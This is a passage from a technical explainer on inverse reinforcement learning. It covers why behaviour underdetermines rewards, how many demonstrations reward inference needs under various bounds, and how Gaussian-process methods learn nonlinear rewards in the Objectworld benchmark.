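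Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) on how much an assistant could lose by not knowing the reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible. This is a worst case over every conceivable reward, including ones nobody would take seriously, so it isn't an estimate of the harm to expect.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

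The pairs in the table look contrived, so a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for any pair that fits needs little extra code to produce the policy. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. The contrived pairs need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest explanations available. A realistic pair must also specify how strong each of the person's biases is, including how that strength varies from one kind of choice to another. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

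Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived pairs of planner and reward are close to the simplest, given a programming language in which basic operations are short. They conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic pairs are much longer. Their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds. This suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine the division between planner and reward, but it doesn't show how much extra code a realistic division needs.

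Reversing the reward requires no conjecture, since it takes only two minus signs. There is no reason to expect the wrong reward to be the longer one, because a planner that picks the lowest number takes no more code than one that picks the highest. Even a small difference in length could matter under a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit, since ten extra bits give odds of about a thousand to one.

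They also answer several proposed repairs:

- **Count running time as well as length.** The planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy itself, so it still does well.
- **Limit the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone.** Each contrived pair already has one trivial half.
- **Require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex.** This excludes the three pairs in the table, but one can use one of them in some states and another in the rest.
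- **Choose a better programming language.** A language that writes the true pair as a single symbol would defeat the argument, but its designer would need to know the true pair first.

Someone who wants to help the walker needs to know which pair is right, even if all the pairs predict the same behaviour, because the pairs differ on which path would be better for the walker. The choice matters less when the goal is only prediction. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* accepts that it doesn't matter which of two scientific theories is right if their predictions are identical, since data never shift the odds between them and either will do for making predictions.

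### Assumptions about people

A stronger reply is that people infer what others want all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

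Inverse reinforcement learning already relies on such assumptions. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the reversed walker, and the soft choice model rules out a planner that ignores its reward. The earlier theorems therefore still hold, since they describe what follows if people choose in a certain way. But the argument does count against the hope that enough behavioural data would also reveal how people choose. Agreement between people is also weaker support than it looks, because people who share an assumption can all be wrong.

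The assumptions don't have to specify every detail of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that starts with a flexible planner close to soft choice and lets it adapt to a person's systematic errors. How much a wrong planner distorts the inferred reward is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

They also consider observing how a decision is made, along with the decision itself. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the tens. Alice is rational under both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

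If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to assume that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. A human brain has no such labels, so the observer would first have to work out what its parts represent.

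## How many demonstrations are needed, and why do richer reward models need more?

More demonstrations improve estimates of everything that behaviour can reveal. At the walker's fork, if the walker takes the dry path 90% of the time, the true value gap is 2.2, and ten walks give an estimate of it with a standard error of about 1.05. A hundred walks reduce the standard error to 0.33, and each further halving takes four times as many walks.

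At the fork, the observer has to estimate only one number. A reward model for a city or a kitchen may have dozens or millions of weights, and the observer has to estimate them all from the same few demonstrations.

### Approximation error and estimation error

An inferred reward can be wrong because the reward class contains no reward that fits the person well, or because there are too few demonstrations to find the best reward in the class. Approximation error is the gap between the person's behaviour and the best prediction from any reward in the class. Estimation error is the additional loss from choosing a reward using limited data.

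Suppose a dog barks at the walker on the dry path, and the walker minds the barking only after dark. A reward based only on mud and walking can't represent that dislike, so its predictions would still be inaccurate however many walks we observed. Adding features for the dog, for darkness and for the two together removes this approximation error but adds three weights to estimate.

Enlarging the class never increases the approximation error, because the best reward in the smaller class is still available. It usually increases the estimation error, because a larger class has more rewards that happen to fit the quirks of a few demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a bound for maximum likelihood in which the two errors are separate terms. Leaving out constants and a factor for how badly the best reward in the class can underestimate the probability of a demonstration,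 it is

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{D(\text{person},\ \text{best in class})}_{\text{approximation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, $D$ measures how different two distributions over trajectories are, and $N$ is the size of the class. More demonstrations shrink only the second term.

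### Measuring the size of a reward class

Size is easiest to define for a finite list of candidate rewards. To judge a candidate, the observer needs to know how much reward the demonstrator earns on average if that candidate is correct. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, calculate how many demonstrations give a good estimate for every candidate at once. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of several bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. If the total reward of a demonstration always lies between 0 and 1, then the estimates for all $N$ candidates are within $t$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

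$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

Reaching an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% probability takes 185 demonstrations for one candidate, 530 for a thousand and 876 for a million. The required number grows slowly with the number of candidates because the chance of a misleading average falls exponentially as demonstrations are added. Having ten times as many candidates multiplies the total chance of a mistake by at most ten, and 115 more demonstrations offset that increase.

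Most reward classes are infinite, since a weight can take any value in a range. But two rewards with nearly the same weights predict nearly the same behaviour, so the observer doesn't have to tell them apart. The covering number of a class is the fewest members needed for every other member to lie within a chosen distance of one of them. This number replaces $N$ in the formula, which adds a small error that depends on the distance.

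Suppose ten values per weight are enough. A class with $d$ weights then has a cover of $10^d$ rewards, whose logarithm is $2.3d$, so each additional weight requires another 115 demonstrations. This is the basic reason why richer reward models need more data. By this calculation, 415 demonstrations are enough for a reward with weights on mud and walking, while a reward with a separate value for each of 25 states needs 3,063.

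Covering numbers also work for classes without a fixed list of weights. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use them to measure the size of a class of policies. Each sample in their setting is one step of a long recorded trajectory. They estimate the policy, then use least squares to select one standard reward from the feasible set. The bound on that reward's error depends on the covering number of the policy class.

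### The best class depends on the amount of data

If the demonstrator is a soft chooser whose true reward is in the class, and the environment has no randomness, the estimation error approaches $d/2n$ as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, where $d$ is the number of reward parameters that affect behaviour. The error is measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average amount by which the inferred policy underestimates the log-probability of a demonstration. At the fork, only one number affects behaviour, so the error is about 0.05 after ten walks and 0.005 after a hundred.

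The table below adds this estimation error to invented approximation errors for three reward classes.

| Weights | Approximation error | Total, 10 demonstrations | Total, 100 demonstrations | Total, 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 2.51 | 0.26 | 0.035 |

The smallest class predicts best up to 26 demonstrations, the middle one from there to about 500, and the largest beyond that. With ten demonstrations, the most realistic class makes by far the worst predictions. The figures for ten demonstrations are rough because the formula describes large samples, but the order of the three classes is as expected.

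Researchers don't know the approximation errors in advance, so they can't use a table like this one to choose a class of reward model. Instead, they usually hold back some of the demonstrations and check which class predicts them best, but this is hard with only three demonstrations.

### Performing as well as the demonstrator

The number of demonstrations needed also depends on what the observer wants to recover. Abbeel and Ng's method only has to match the expert's feature totals to earn as much reward as the expert, so it needs enough expert trajectories to estimate those totals closely.

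The number of demonstrations needed depends on what one assumes about the weights. For example, an observer might use 22 features, as in the study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with each feature's total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The observer wants to know the expert's average reward to within 0.1, whatever the true weights are.

- **The absolute weights add up to at most 1.** The error in the reward is then no larger than the largest error in any single total. Each total has to be accurate to within 0.1, which takes 339 trajectories, and the number grows with the logarithm of the number of features.
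- **The squared weights add up to at most 1.** The expert can now care moderately about all 22 features at once, so small errors in many totals can add up. Each total has to be accurate to within $0.1/\sqrt{22}$, or about 0.02. By the same calculation, this takes 7,458 trajectories, and the number grows slightly faster than the number of features.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a sharper bound for the second case. The loss is at most proportional to $\sqrt{v/n}$, plus a smaller term, where $v$ is the sum of the variances of the feature totals. Features that hardly vary between demonstrations therefore add little to the number of demonstrations needed.

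Guarantees of this type go back to work such as Syed and Schapire's (2007). They hold for any reward in the class, so the observer doesn't need to know which one is right. But the error falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

### Faster learning with linear rewards

For linear rewards and soft choice, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the excess KL divergence (the part not due to approximation error) and the squared error in the weights both fall as $1/n$, where $n$ is again the number of expert trajectories. A tenfold improvement in either measure now takes ten times as many trajectories instead of a hundred times as many.

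The improvement comes from the shape of the loss function. With $n$ demonstrations, the observed feature totals differ from their true averages by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which shifts the best-fitting weights by a similar amount. The loss is bowl-shaped and almost flat at the bottom, so this shift raises it only in proportion to the square of the shift, or about $1/n$.

The faster rate applies to how well the model predicts the person's trajectories. The weights converge no faster than at the fork. If their squared error falls as $1/n$, their error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as the standard error of the walker's gap. The paper's bound on lost reward also falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

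The squared error also counts changes in the weights more heavily the more they affect behaviour. Changes with no effect, such as those made by shaping, don't count at all, so the result doesn't remove the ambiguity described in the previous section.

For small data sets, a more important caveat is that the guarantee applies only when the number of demonstrations passes a threshold. This threshold rises with the number of weights and is high if some combination of weights hardly affects behaviour. A second version of the guarantee has no threshold but includes larger constants, and neither version is very informative when there are only three demonstrations.

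The paper also proves a lower bound that holds even when the environment has no randomness and the observer already knows the weights to within a small neighbourhood. For any estimation method, some true weights in that neighbourhood lead to a squared error of at least a constant times $d/n$, with a probability of at least one half. The constant in the proof is about 1/6,900, so the bound is too loose to predict actual errors. Because the bound grows with $d$, it still shows that no algorithm can learn a large linear class as quickly as a small one without further information about the reward.

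### Maximum likelihood and min-max inference

These faster rates are for a method called min-max inference, which looks different from maximum likelihood. It chooses the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best possible behaviour. For each candidate reward, an inner maximisation finds the policy with the highest sum of reward and entropy, and this highest sum is the soft value of the starting point, $V_r(s_0)$. An outer minimisation then picks the reward with the smallest shortfall:

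$$\min_r \; \Big[ V_r(s_0) - \text{average total reward of the demonstrations under } r \Big]$$

The first section showed that, without randomness, this shortfall is also the negative log-likelihood that maximum likelihood minimises. In a random environment, the two differ by a term for luck. With the rationality coefficient at 1, every trajectory satisfies

$$V_r(s_0) - \text{total reward} + \text{luck} = -\sum_t \log \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)$$

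Luck is the value of each state the person reached minus the value expected just before the move, summed over the trajectory.

In the frozen pond example, crossing is worth 5 if the ice holds and −4 on average, and the soft value of the starting point is about 1. If the walker crosses once and the ice holds, the shortfall is $1 - 5 = -4$ and the luck is $5 - (-4) = 9$. Their sum, 5, is the negative logarithm of the walker's 0.7% chance of stepping onto the ice.

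The two methods therefore choose the same reward when the environment has no randomness. They also agree in the limit of unlimited data, because luck averages out to zero. With a few demonstrations in a random environment they can disagree, because min-max inference fits the lucky outcome as if the walker had chosen it, while the likelihood depends only on the decision to cross. (The update in the first section, which subtracts expected feature totals from observed ones, is the min-max update.)

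Each method has an advantage when the environment is random. Min-max inference is a convex problem, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The likelihood is generally not convex, but it isn't affected by the noise that random outcomes add, so it should need fewer demonstrations. Nobody yet knows whether one algorithm can have both advantages.

### When copying actions needs fewer demonstrations

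In the same analysis, copying the person's actions by fitting a policy with maximum likelihood is equivalent to min-max inference with a particular reward class, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability under one of the candidate policies. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore need fewer demonstrations only if it uses a smaller reward class than this one.

According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved that copying also has an error of order $d/n$, where $d$ is now the number of weights in the policy. So the better method is the one that needs fewer weights to describe the person.

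In a maze with 100 squares and four actions in each, a policy with separate probabilities for every square has 300 free parameters, so reducing the KL divergence to 0.05 takes about 3,000 trajectories. If a reward with five features explains the same behaviour, about 50 trajectories are enough. But a reward with a separate value for every square and action has 400 parameters, of which shaping leaves 100 undetermined. The remaining 300 are as many as the policy has, so inferring this reward doesn't reduce the number of trajectories needed.

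Copying behaviour directly works better than inferring a reward when the behaviour is simple and no reward in the class explains it. For example, someone who always turns left is following a single rule, but a reward based on distance and mud may never reproduce that behaviour.

In a long task, a small error can take a copied policy into states the person never visited, where it makes larger errors. The same paper cites a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in the worst case, such errors can grow exponentially with task length for a broad group of methods that copy actions without a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this if it has an accurate model of the environment and its class of possible rewards includes the one that matters.

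### Samples spent on learning the environment

All the numbers so far are for an observer who knows the transition probabilities. Several well-known bounds instead apply to an observer who knows the demonstrator's policy but has to learn where each action leads. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies how many observed transitions are needed to find one reward that makes the known policy optimal. An observer with a poor estimate of the transitions may find a reward that makes the policy optimal only in the estimated environment.

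Komanduru and Honorio interpret Ng and Russell's inequalities geometrically. Each combination of a state and an alternative action corresponds to a point, and a reward corresponds to a plane through the origin. The reward makes the policy optimal if all the points are on the same side of the plane or on it. If every suitable plane touches one of the points, the slightest error in the estimated transitions can move that point to the other side, and no finite number of samples guarantees a correct answer. They therefore require a margin: some reward must make every alternative action worse by at least a fixed amount. The number of samples required by their bound grows with the inverse square of the margin.

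In a second paper, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) constructed many problems that look almost the same but need different rewards. With too few transitions, an algorithm can't distinguish between them. They then tested five methods, including a Bayesian one and one based on Gaussian processes, on a problem with seven states, seven actions and a margin of 0.0032. When the number of samples was near or below the lower bound, every method found a correct reward less than half the time, and performance improved only well above the bound.

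For this problem, the lower bound is about 370 samples, and the upper bound from the first paper is at least 200 million for 95% confidence. The experiment is consistent with both, but the bounds differ by a factor of more than 500,000, which is too wide a range for deciding how much data to collect.

They also provide little information about how many demonstrations a person has to give. A robot can learn where its actions lead without demonstrations, by trying them out or using a simulator.

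### Learning the whole feasible reward set

An observer could try to recover every reward that explains the behaviour, instead of just one. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove upper and lower bounds on the number of samples this requires, which match up to logarithmic factors. For each sample, the algorithm chooses any state, action and time step, and receives a random next state and the action the expert would take. The estimated set of rewards is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ of the true set if each reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action.

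With 25 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, meeting this standard on the hardest problem takes at least 57,000 queries on average, for an accuracy of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 with 99% confidence. The feasible set includes rewards that make any given state valuable, so the algorithm needs accurate probabilities for every possible next state. The main theorems assume that the expert's policy is known, so the queries are again used to learn the environment.

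A smaller reward class can make it harder to estimate the set of rewards that explain a person's choices. Suppose one action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time and to a bad state otherwise, while the alternative leads to each state half the time. A person who prefers the good state takes the first action. If the observer estimates that the first action reaches the good state slightly less than half the time, and the reward may depend only on the state, the observer has to conclude that the person prefers the bad state. If the reward can also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the first action would explain the choice, and the estimated set would stay close to the true one.

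Lazzati and colleagues show that learning the feasible set can take as many queries as there are states, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In a simple version of their proof, a customer visits 1,000 cafés and orders tea or coffee in each. The reward has a single weight, the value of tea compared with coffee. If the customer orders tea everywhere, any weight of 0 or more explains the behaviour. If the customer orders coffee in just one café and tea in the rest, only a weight of 0 makes all the choices optimal. An algorithm that has checked 999 cafés and found tea in all of them still can't determine which set is right, so it has to check the last café too.

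The difficulty comes from classifying each reward as either feasible or not. Lazzati and colleagues instead score each candidate reward by the difference between the highest average anyone could earn under it and the average the expert earns. With a weight of 1 on tea, a single coffee lowers the expert's average by only 0.001. The two cases in the café example therefore get almost the same score, and the algorithm doesn't need to distinguish them.

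For linear rewards, the number of expert trajectories needed to estimate this score grows with the number of features and no longer depends on the number of states. The algorithm also explores the environment by itself, which can take many more trajectories, but these don't require the expert's time.

The score also has a drawback, because rewards with opposite implications can score the same. In an example from the paper, someone picks a muffin over cake and soup. A reward that assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the cake has a score of 0.01, and so does one that assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the soup. The method identifies which rewards are plausible but doesn't select one.

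The next table gives the growth rates of these bounds for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $d$ features, omitting constants and some logarithms. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ has a different meaning in each row.

| Source | What the samples have to reveal | One sample | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Linear reward weights, to a squared error of ε | Expert trajectory | d/ε |
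| Komanduru and Honorio | One reward for a known policy (sufficient) | Observed transition | S² log(SA) / margin² |
| Komanduru and Honorio | One reward for a known policy (necessary) | Step of a trajectory | S log S |
| Metelli and colleagues | The whole feasible set, with fixed transition probabilities | Query to the environment | H²SA(S + log 1/δ)/ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues | The whole feasible set, with linear rewards | Query to the expert | At least S |
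| Lazzati and colleagues | The score of every linear reward | Expert trajectory | H³d/ε² |

### How long it takes to see every state

An observer who can't choose the queries has to wait for states to appear in the demonstrations. Komanduru and Honorio's upper bound assumes that every state is reachable with at least some minimum probability.

Suppose there are 25 states and each demonstration visits any given state with probability at least 0.1. The chance that $n$ independent demonstrations all miss a particular state is at most $0.9^n$, which is less than $e^{-0.1n}$. The chance that they miss at least one of the 25 is at most 25 times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

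$$25\,e^{-0.1n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(25/0.05)}{0.1} \approx 62.1$$

so 63 demonstrations are enough to see every state with 95% probability. (Using $0.9^n$ directly gives 59.) If every state has exactly a 10% chance, three demonstrations leave about 18 of the 25 states unseen on average, and ten leave about nine.

The number of demonstrations needed depends much more on how rare the rarest states are than on how many states there are. Increasing the number of states from 25 to 250 raises it only from 63 to 86. With 25 states, if the rarest appear in one demonstration out of a hundred, it rises to 622. Dangerous situations are often rare in demonstrations because competent people avoid them, so the observer may have the least data about what to do in an emergency.

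Seeing a state once is also not enough to learn how the person behaves there. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the probability of one action to within 0.1 takes 185 visits. If the state comes up once every ten demonstrations, that takes about 1,850 demonstrations.

A reward based on features avoids most of this, because all states share the same weights. An observer who sees how the walker treats one muddy path learns about every other muddy path. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* can therefore drop the assumption, common in earlier work on recovering reward weights, that the demonstrations cover all the states. If the reward instead has a separate value for every state, the observer learns nothing directly about the reward in one state from seeing another.

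### Why the bounds can overstate the need

Most of these numbers are guarantees for the hardest problem of a given size, and real problems are usually easier, so they don't rule out learning something from three demonstrations. According to Metelli and colleagues, finding bounds that adapt to the problem at hand is an open question.

Hoeffding's inequality, for example, allows for behaviour that varies as much as possible, so it requires 185 walks to estimate to within 0.1 how often the walker takes the dry path. Someone who takes it 90% of the time is fairly consistent, so an ordinary confidence interval reaches the same accuracy after about 35 walks.

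Structure in the reward can save many more demonstrations. Suppose there are 100 possible features, with ten values per weight as before. By the earlier formula, learning all 100 weights takes about 11,700 demonstrations. If the observer knows that only three features matter, but not which three, there are 161,700 ways to choose them and 1,000 combinations of weights for each choice. Learning a reward from this smaller class takes about 1,130 demonstrations, and most of the saving comes from knowing that the reward is sparse.

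Smoothness has a similar effect. On a path with 100 places and ten possible reward levels at each, there are $10^{100}$ candidate rewards if the levels are unrelated, and the formula again gives about 11,700 demonstrations. If the reward instead changes by at most one level over any ten places, the levels at every tenth place determine the rest to within about one level. That leaves fewer than 200,000 combinations, for which the formula gives about 790 demonstrations. Belomestny and colleagues apply the same principle to neural networks, deriving error rates that depend on how smooth the Q-values are.

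The observer has to assume that the reward is sparse or smooth, because the demonstrations don't provide this information. A wrong assumption causes approximation error. For example, if the walker avoids a single spot on the path because of a wasps' nest, a class of smooth rewards can't represent that, and more demonstrations won't correct the error.

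## How does a Gaussian process learn a nonlinear reward from few demonstrations?

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which here are possible rewards. It can represent almost any smooth function of the features, including a dislike of mud that applies only after dark. Used as a prior, it gives a low probability to rewards that vary wildly with the features.

### Similar places, similar rewards

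Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give the standard definition in a chapter called *Regression*: any finite number of the function's values have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two functions specify the process. The mean function gives the expected value at each input, and researchers usually set it to zero. The kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

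$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|x-x'|^2\right)$$

Each value has a variance of 1 under this kernel, so $k$ is also the correlation between two values. This correlation is close to 1 for nearby inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart.

Suppose the walker's village has two muddy lanes. The mud is one inch deep in lane A and two inches deep in lane B, so the correlation between their rewards is $\rho = e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. The observer starts with an estimate of 0 for each lane, with a standard deviation of 1, and then learns that lane A has a reward of −2. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* gives the rule for updating one value after observing another. With this prior, the new estimate for lane B is $\rho$ times the observed value, or −1.21, and the new standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or 0.80.

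| Mud in lane B | Correlation with lane A | Estimated reward of B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 inches | 0.88 | −1.76 | 0.47 |
| 2 inches | 0.61 | −1.21 | 0.80 |
| 4 inches | 0.01 | −0.02 | 1.00 |

The observer has never seen anyone in lane B, but can still estimate its reward if the lanes are similar enough. With matrices in place of single numbers, the same calculation works for any number of observed and unobserved places.

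Rasmussen and Williams show that a linear model with a Gaussian prior on its weights is a Gaussian process. The squared exponential kernel corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many features, each with its own weight. This model can still learn from a few observations because the prior makes most combinations of weights very improbable. The amount of data a model needs therefore doesn't depend only on how many weights it has.

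### Rewards as hidden outputs

Standard Gaussian process methods need examples of inputs paired with their outputs, such as a lane and its reward, but an observer sees only what the walker does. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) therefore treats the rewards as hidden outputs. Its algorithm estimates them along with the kernel's settings, using the soft choice model from maximum entropy inference to link rewards to actions.

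Suppose that on three evenings the walker chooses a paved road over lane A, which is equally long, and the observer knows that the road has a reward of zero. Balancing these three choices against the prior gives lane A an estimated reward of −0.88, by the same calculation as for the value gap after three dry walks. The kernel then gives lane B an estimate of $0.61 \times (-0.88) \approx -0.53$, so the observer expects the walker to avoid lane B 63% of the time.

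If the walker also avoids lane B on three evenings, the evidence from each lane lowers the estimated reward of the other. Both estimates move to about −1.15, compared with −0.88 for an observer who treats the lanes as unrelated.

The full algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Take a set of feature values, called inducing points, with a current guess of the reward $u$ at each one and a current guess of the kernel's settings.
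2. Use the kernel to extend these rewards to every state.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the resulting reward, and calculate how probable the demonstrated actions are.
4. Calculate how probable the guessed rewards and kernel settings are under the prior.
5. Adjust the guesses to raise the product of the two probabilities.

The second step uses an approximation. Given the rewards at the inducing points, the Gaussian process assigns a whole distribution to the reward at every other state. An exact method would average the likelihood over that distribution, but the average has no closed form. Levine and colleagues used only the mean,

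$$r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u,$$

where $K_{uu}$ contains the covariances between the inducing points and $K_{ru}$ contains the covariances between all the states and the inducing points. They considered this a good fit for the purpose, since the mean is also the most likely reward in a new environment.

### Learning which features matter

The squared exponential kernel gives every feature equal weight. Suppose the observer also records how many crows are in each lane. If two lanes had the same mud but one had three more crows, the correlation between their rewards would be only 0.01, so the observer would have to learn them almost separately. Irrelevant features therefore cancel much of the benefit of assuming smoothness.

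The 2011 algorithm gives each feature its own weight $\lambda_k$ in the kernel:

$$k(x,x') = c\,\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lambda_k\,(x_k-x'_k)^2\right)$$

Here $c$ sets the overall variance of the reward. If the weight on crows falls to zero, the two lanes have a correlation of 1, and everything the observer learns about one lane's reward applies to the other. The weights measure how relevant each feature is to the reward, but not whether the person likes or dislikes it. A high weight on mud means only that the reward may change quickly as the mud gets deeper.

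Levine and colleagues also added a penalty of $\sum_k \log(\lambda_k+1)$. The penalty rises most steeply when a weight is near zero, so it removes features that contribute little while hardly affecting those with large weights.

### Choosing the inducing points

The most direct choice of inducing points is every state in the environment, but each update then requires inverting a matrix with one row per state. The computation needed for the inversion grows with the cube of the number of points. A 32 by 32 grid has 1,024 states, and using 128 inducing points instead reduces this computation by a factor of about 500.

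The number of points needed depends in principle on the complexity of the reward. Two well-placed points are enough for a reward that has one value in one region and another everywhere else. Since nobody knows the reward in advance, Levine and colleagues used every state the demonstrations visited and added random states until they had the number they wanted.

This choice affects accuracy as well as speed. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the location of the points strongly affects whether the method can represent the true reward. If no point lies near some combination of features, the estimate there returns to the prior mean of zero.

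### The Bayesian Occam's razor

Leaving out constants, the algorithm maximises

$$\underbrace{\log P(D \mid r)}_{\text{demonstrations}} \;\underbrace{-\;\tfrac{1}{2}u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}u \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K_{uu}|}_{\text{Gaussian process prior}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log P(\theta)}_{\text{kernel settings}}$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\theta$ stands for $c$ and the feature weights. The first of the two prior terms measures how well the rewards fit the pattern the kernel expects. The second contains the determinant of $K_{uu}$, which is larger when the kernel allows the rewards to vary independently, so it acts as a penalty on complexity.

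If two places differ only in the number of crows, a flexible kernel treats their rewards as unrelated, while a simple one gives them a correlation of 0.9. The table shows the sum of the two prior terms for two pairs of rewards, with $c=1$.

| Rewards at the two places | Unrelated | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | −1.00 | 0.30 |
| −1 and +1 | −1.00 | −9.17 |

If both places have a reward of −1, the simple kernel makes this pair of rewards about 3.7 times as probable as the flexible kernel does. If the rewards are −1 and +1, the flexible kernel makes the pair about 3,500 times as probable as the simple one does. The algorithm can therefore keep the crows only when they matter, without holding back any demonstrations to compare the two kernels.

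This effect is called the Bayesian Occam's razor. Rasmussen and Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor*, explain it through the evidence, which is the probability that a model would produce the observed data with parameters drawn at random from the prior. A very simple model is unlikely to produce the data, while a very complex one could produce so many different data sets that each gets only a small probability. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, illustrates this by fitting curves with different length-scales, where the length-scale is the distance over which a function can change significantly. A short length-scale fits the data almost exactly, but a longer one has higher evidence.

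Rasmussen and Ghahramani also show that Occam's razor doesn't always penalise extra parameters. They fitted sums of waves to 24 noisy points from a step function. When the prior allowed waves of every frequency to be equally large, the evidence was highest for a model with about six frequencies. When the prior made high-frequency waves small, adding more of them changed neither the evidence nor the predictions. The earlier rule that a reward with more weights needs more demonstrations therefore depends on the prior leaving those weights free to vary.

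However, the version in the 2011 algorithm is less reliable than the full one. The evidence averages over all possible rewards, while the algorithm searches for the single most probable combination of rewards and kernel settings. If all the guessed rewards and the overall variance $c$ approach zero, the determinant term grows without limit. With two unrelated places, it adds 4.6 to the objective at $c = 0.01$ and 9.2 at $c = 0.0001$. A zero reward makes the demonstrations look like random behaviour, but the log-likelihood of the demonstrations stays finite, so the algorithm could always raise its objective by moving the rewards and $c$ closer to zero. The result would imply that the person has no preferences.

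Levine and colleagues prevented this with a further penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(K_{uu}^{-2})$, which subtracts 10,000 at $c = 0.01$ in the same example. So part of the control on complexity came from a penalty they designed to provide it.

### Objectworld

To test the algorithm, Levine and colleagues built Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid with randomly placed coloured objects. An agent can step in four directions or stay still, and 30% of the time it moves in a different, random direction. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The features are the distances to the nearest object of each inner colour and of each outer colour, given either as continuous numbers or as answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the distance is less than three.

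Only two outer colours affect the reward, and the others are distractors. The reward is positive when the agent is within three squares of colour 1 and within two squares of colour 2, negative when it is near colour 1 but not colour 2, and zero everywhere else. Being near colour 2 is therefore valuable only near colour 1, but a weighted sum of the two features would give it the same value everywhere.

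The algorithm received between 4 and 128 paths of eight steps each, which came from a simulated soft chooser. Levine and colleagues measured the expected value difference in the original grid and in four new grids with different object positions, and repeated each test eight times. They compared the results with those of several earlier methods:

- Maximum entropy inference with a linear reward, with and without a penalty that favours sparse weights.
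- FIRL, an earlier method of their own, which constructs nonlinear features but assumes an optimal demonstrator.
- Several other margin-based methods, which performed worse than these.

With 16 or more paths, the Gaussian process consistently found rewards that performed as well as the true one. Sixteen paths contain at most 128 different states, an eighth of the grid. The learned rewards also worked well in the new grids. With 32 paths, the method maintained its performance as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12.

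The linear methods improved with more paths, but they couldn't represent the true reward. FIRL could represent it, but it treated the demonstrator's random moves as optimal and so learned an overly complex reward.

By the worst-case formula from the previous section, learning a reward with a separate value for each of the 1,024 squares would take about 118,000 demonstrations. The gap between that number and 16 shows how much prior structure can reduce the demonstrations needed, though some of the reduction came from the features themselves. Two of the 128 yes-or-no features in the two-colour version were enough to determine the reward exactly. The algorithm had to find those two and learn how they combine, but it didn't have to discover that the reward depended on distance to coloured objects.

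In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh later reran the 2011 method on a two-colour grid of the same size. The table shows each method's expected value difference, averaged over eight runs. It includes their own variant, which also learns from demonstrations of what not to do.

| Method | 10 demonstrations | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
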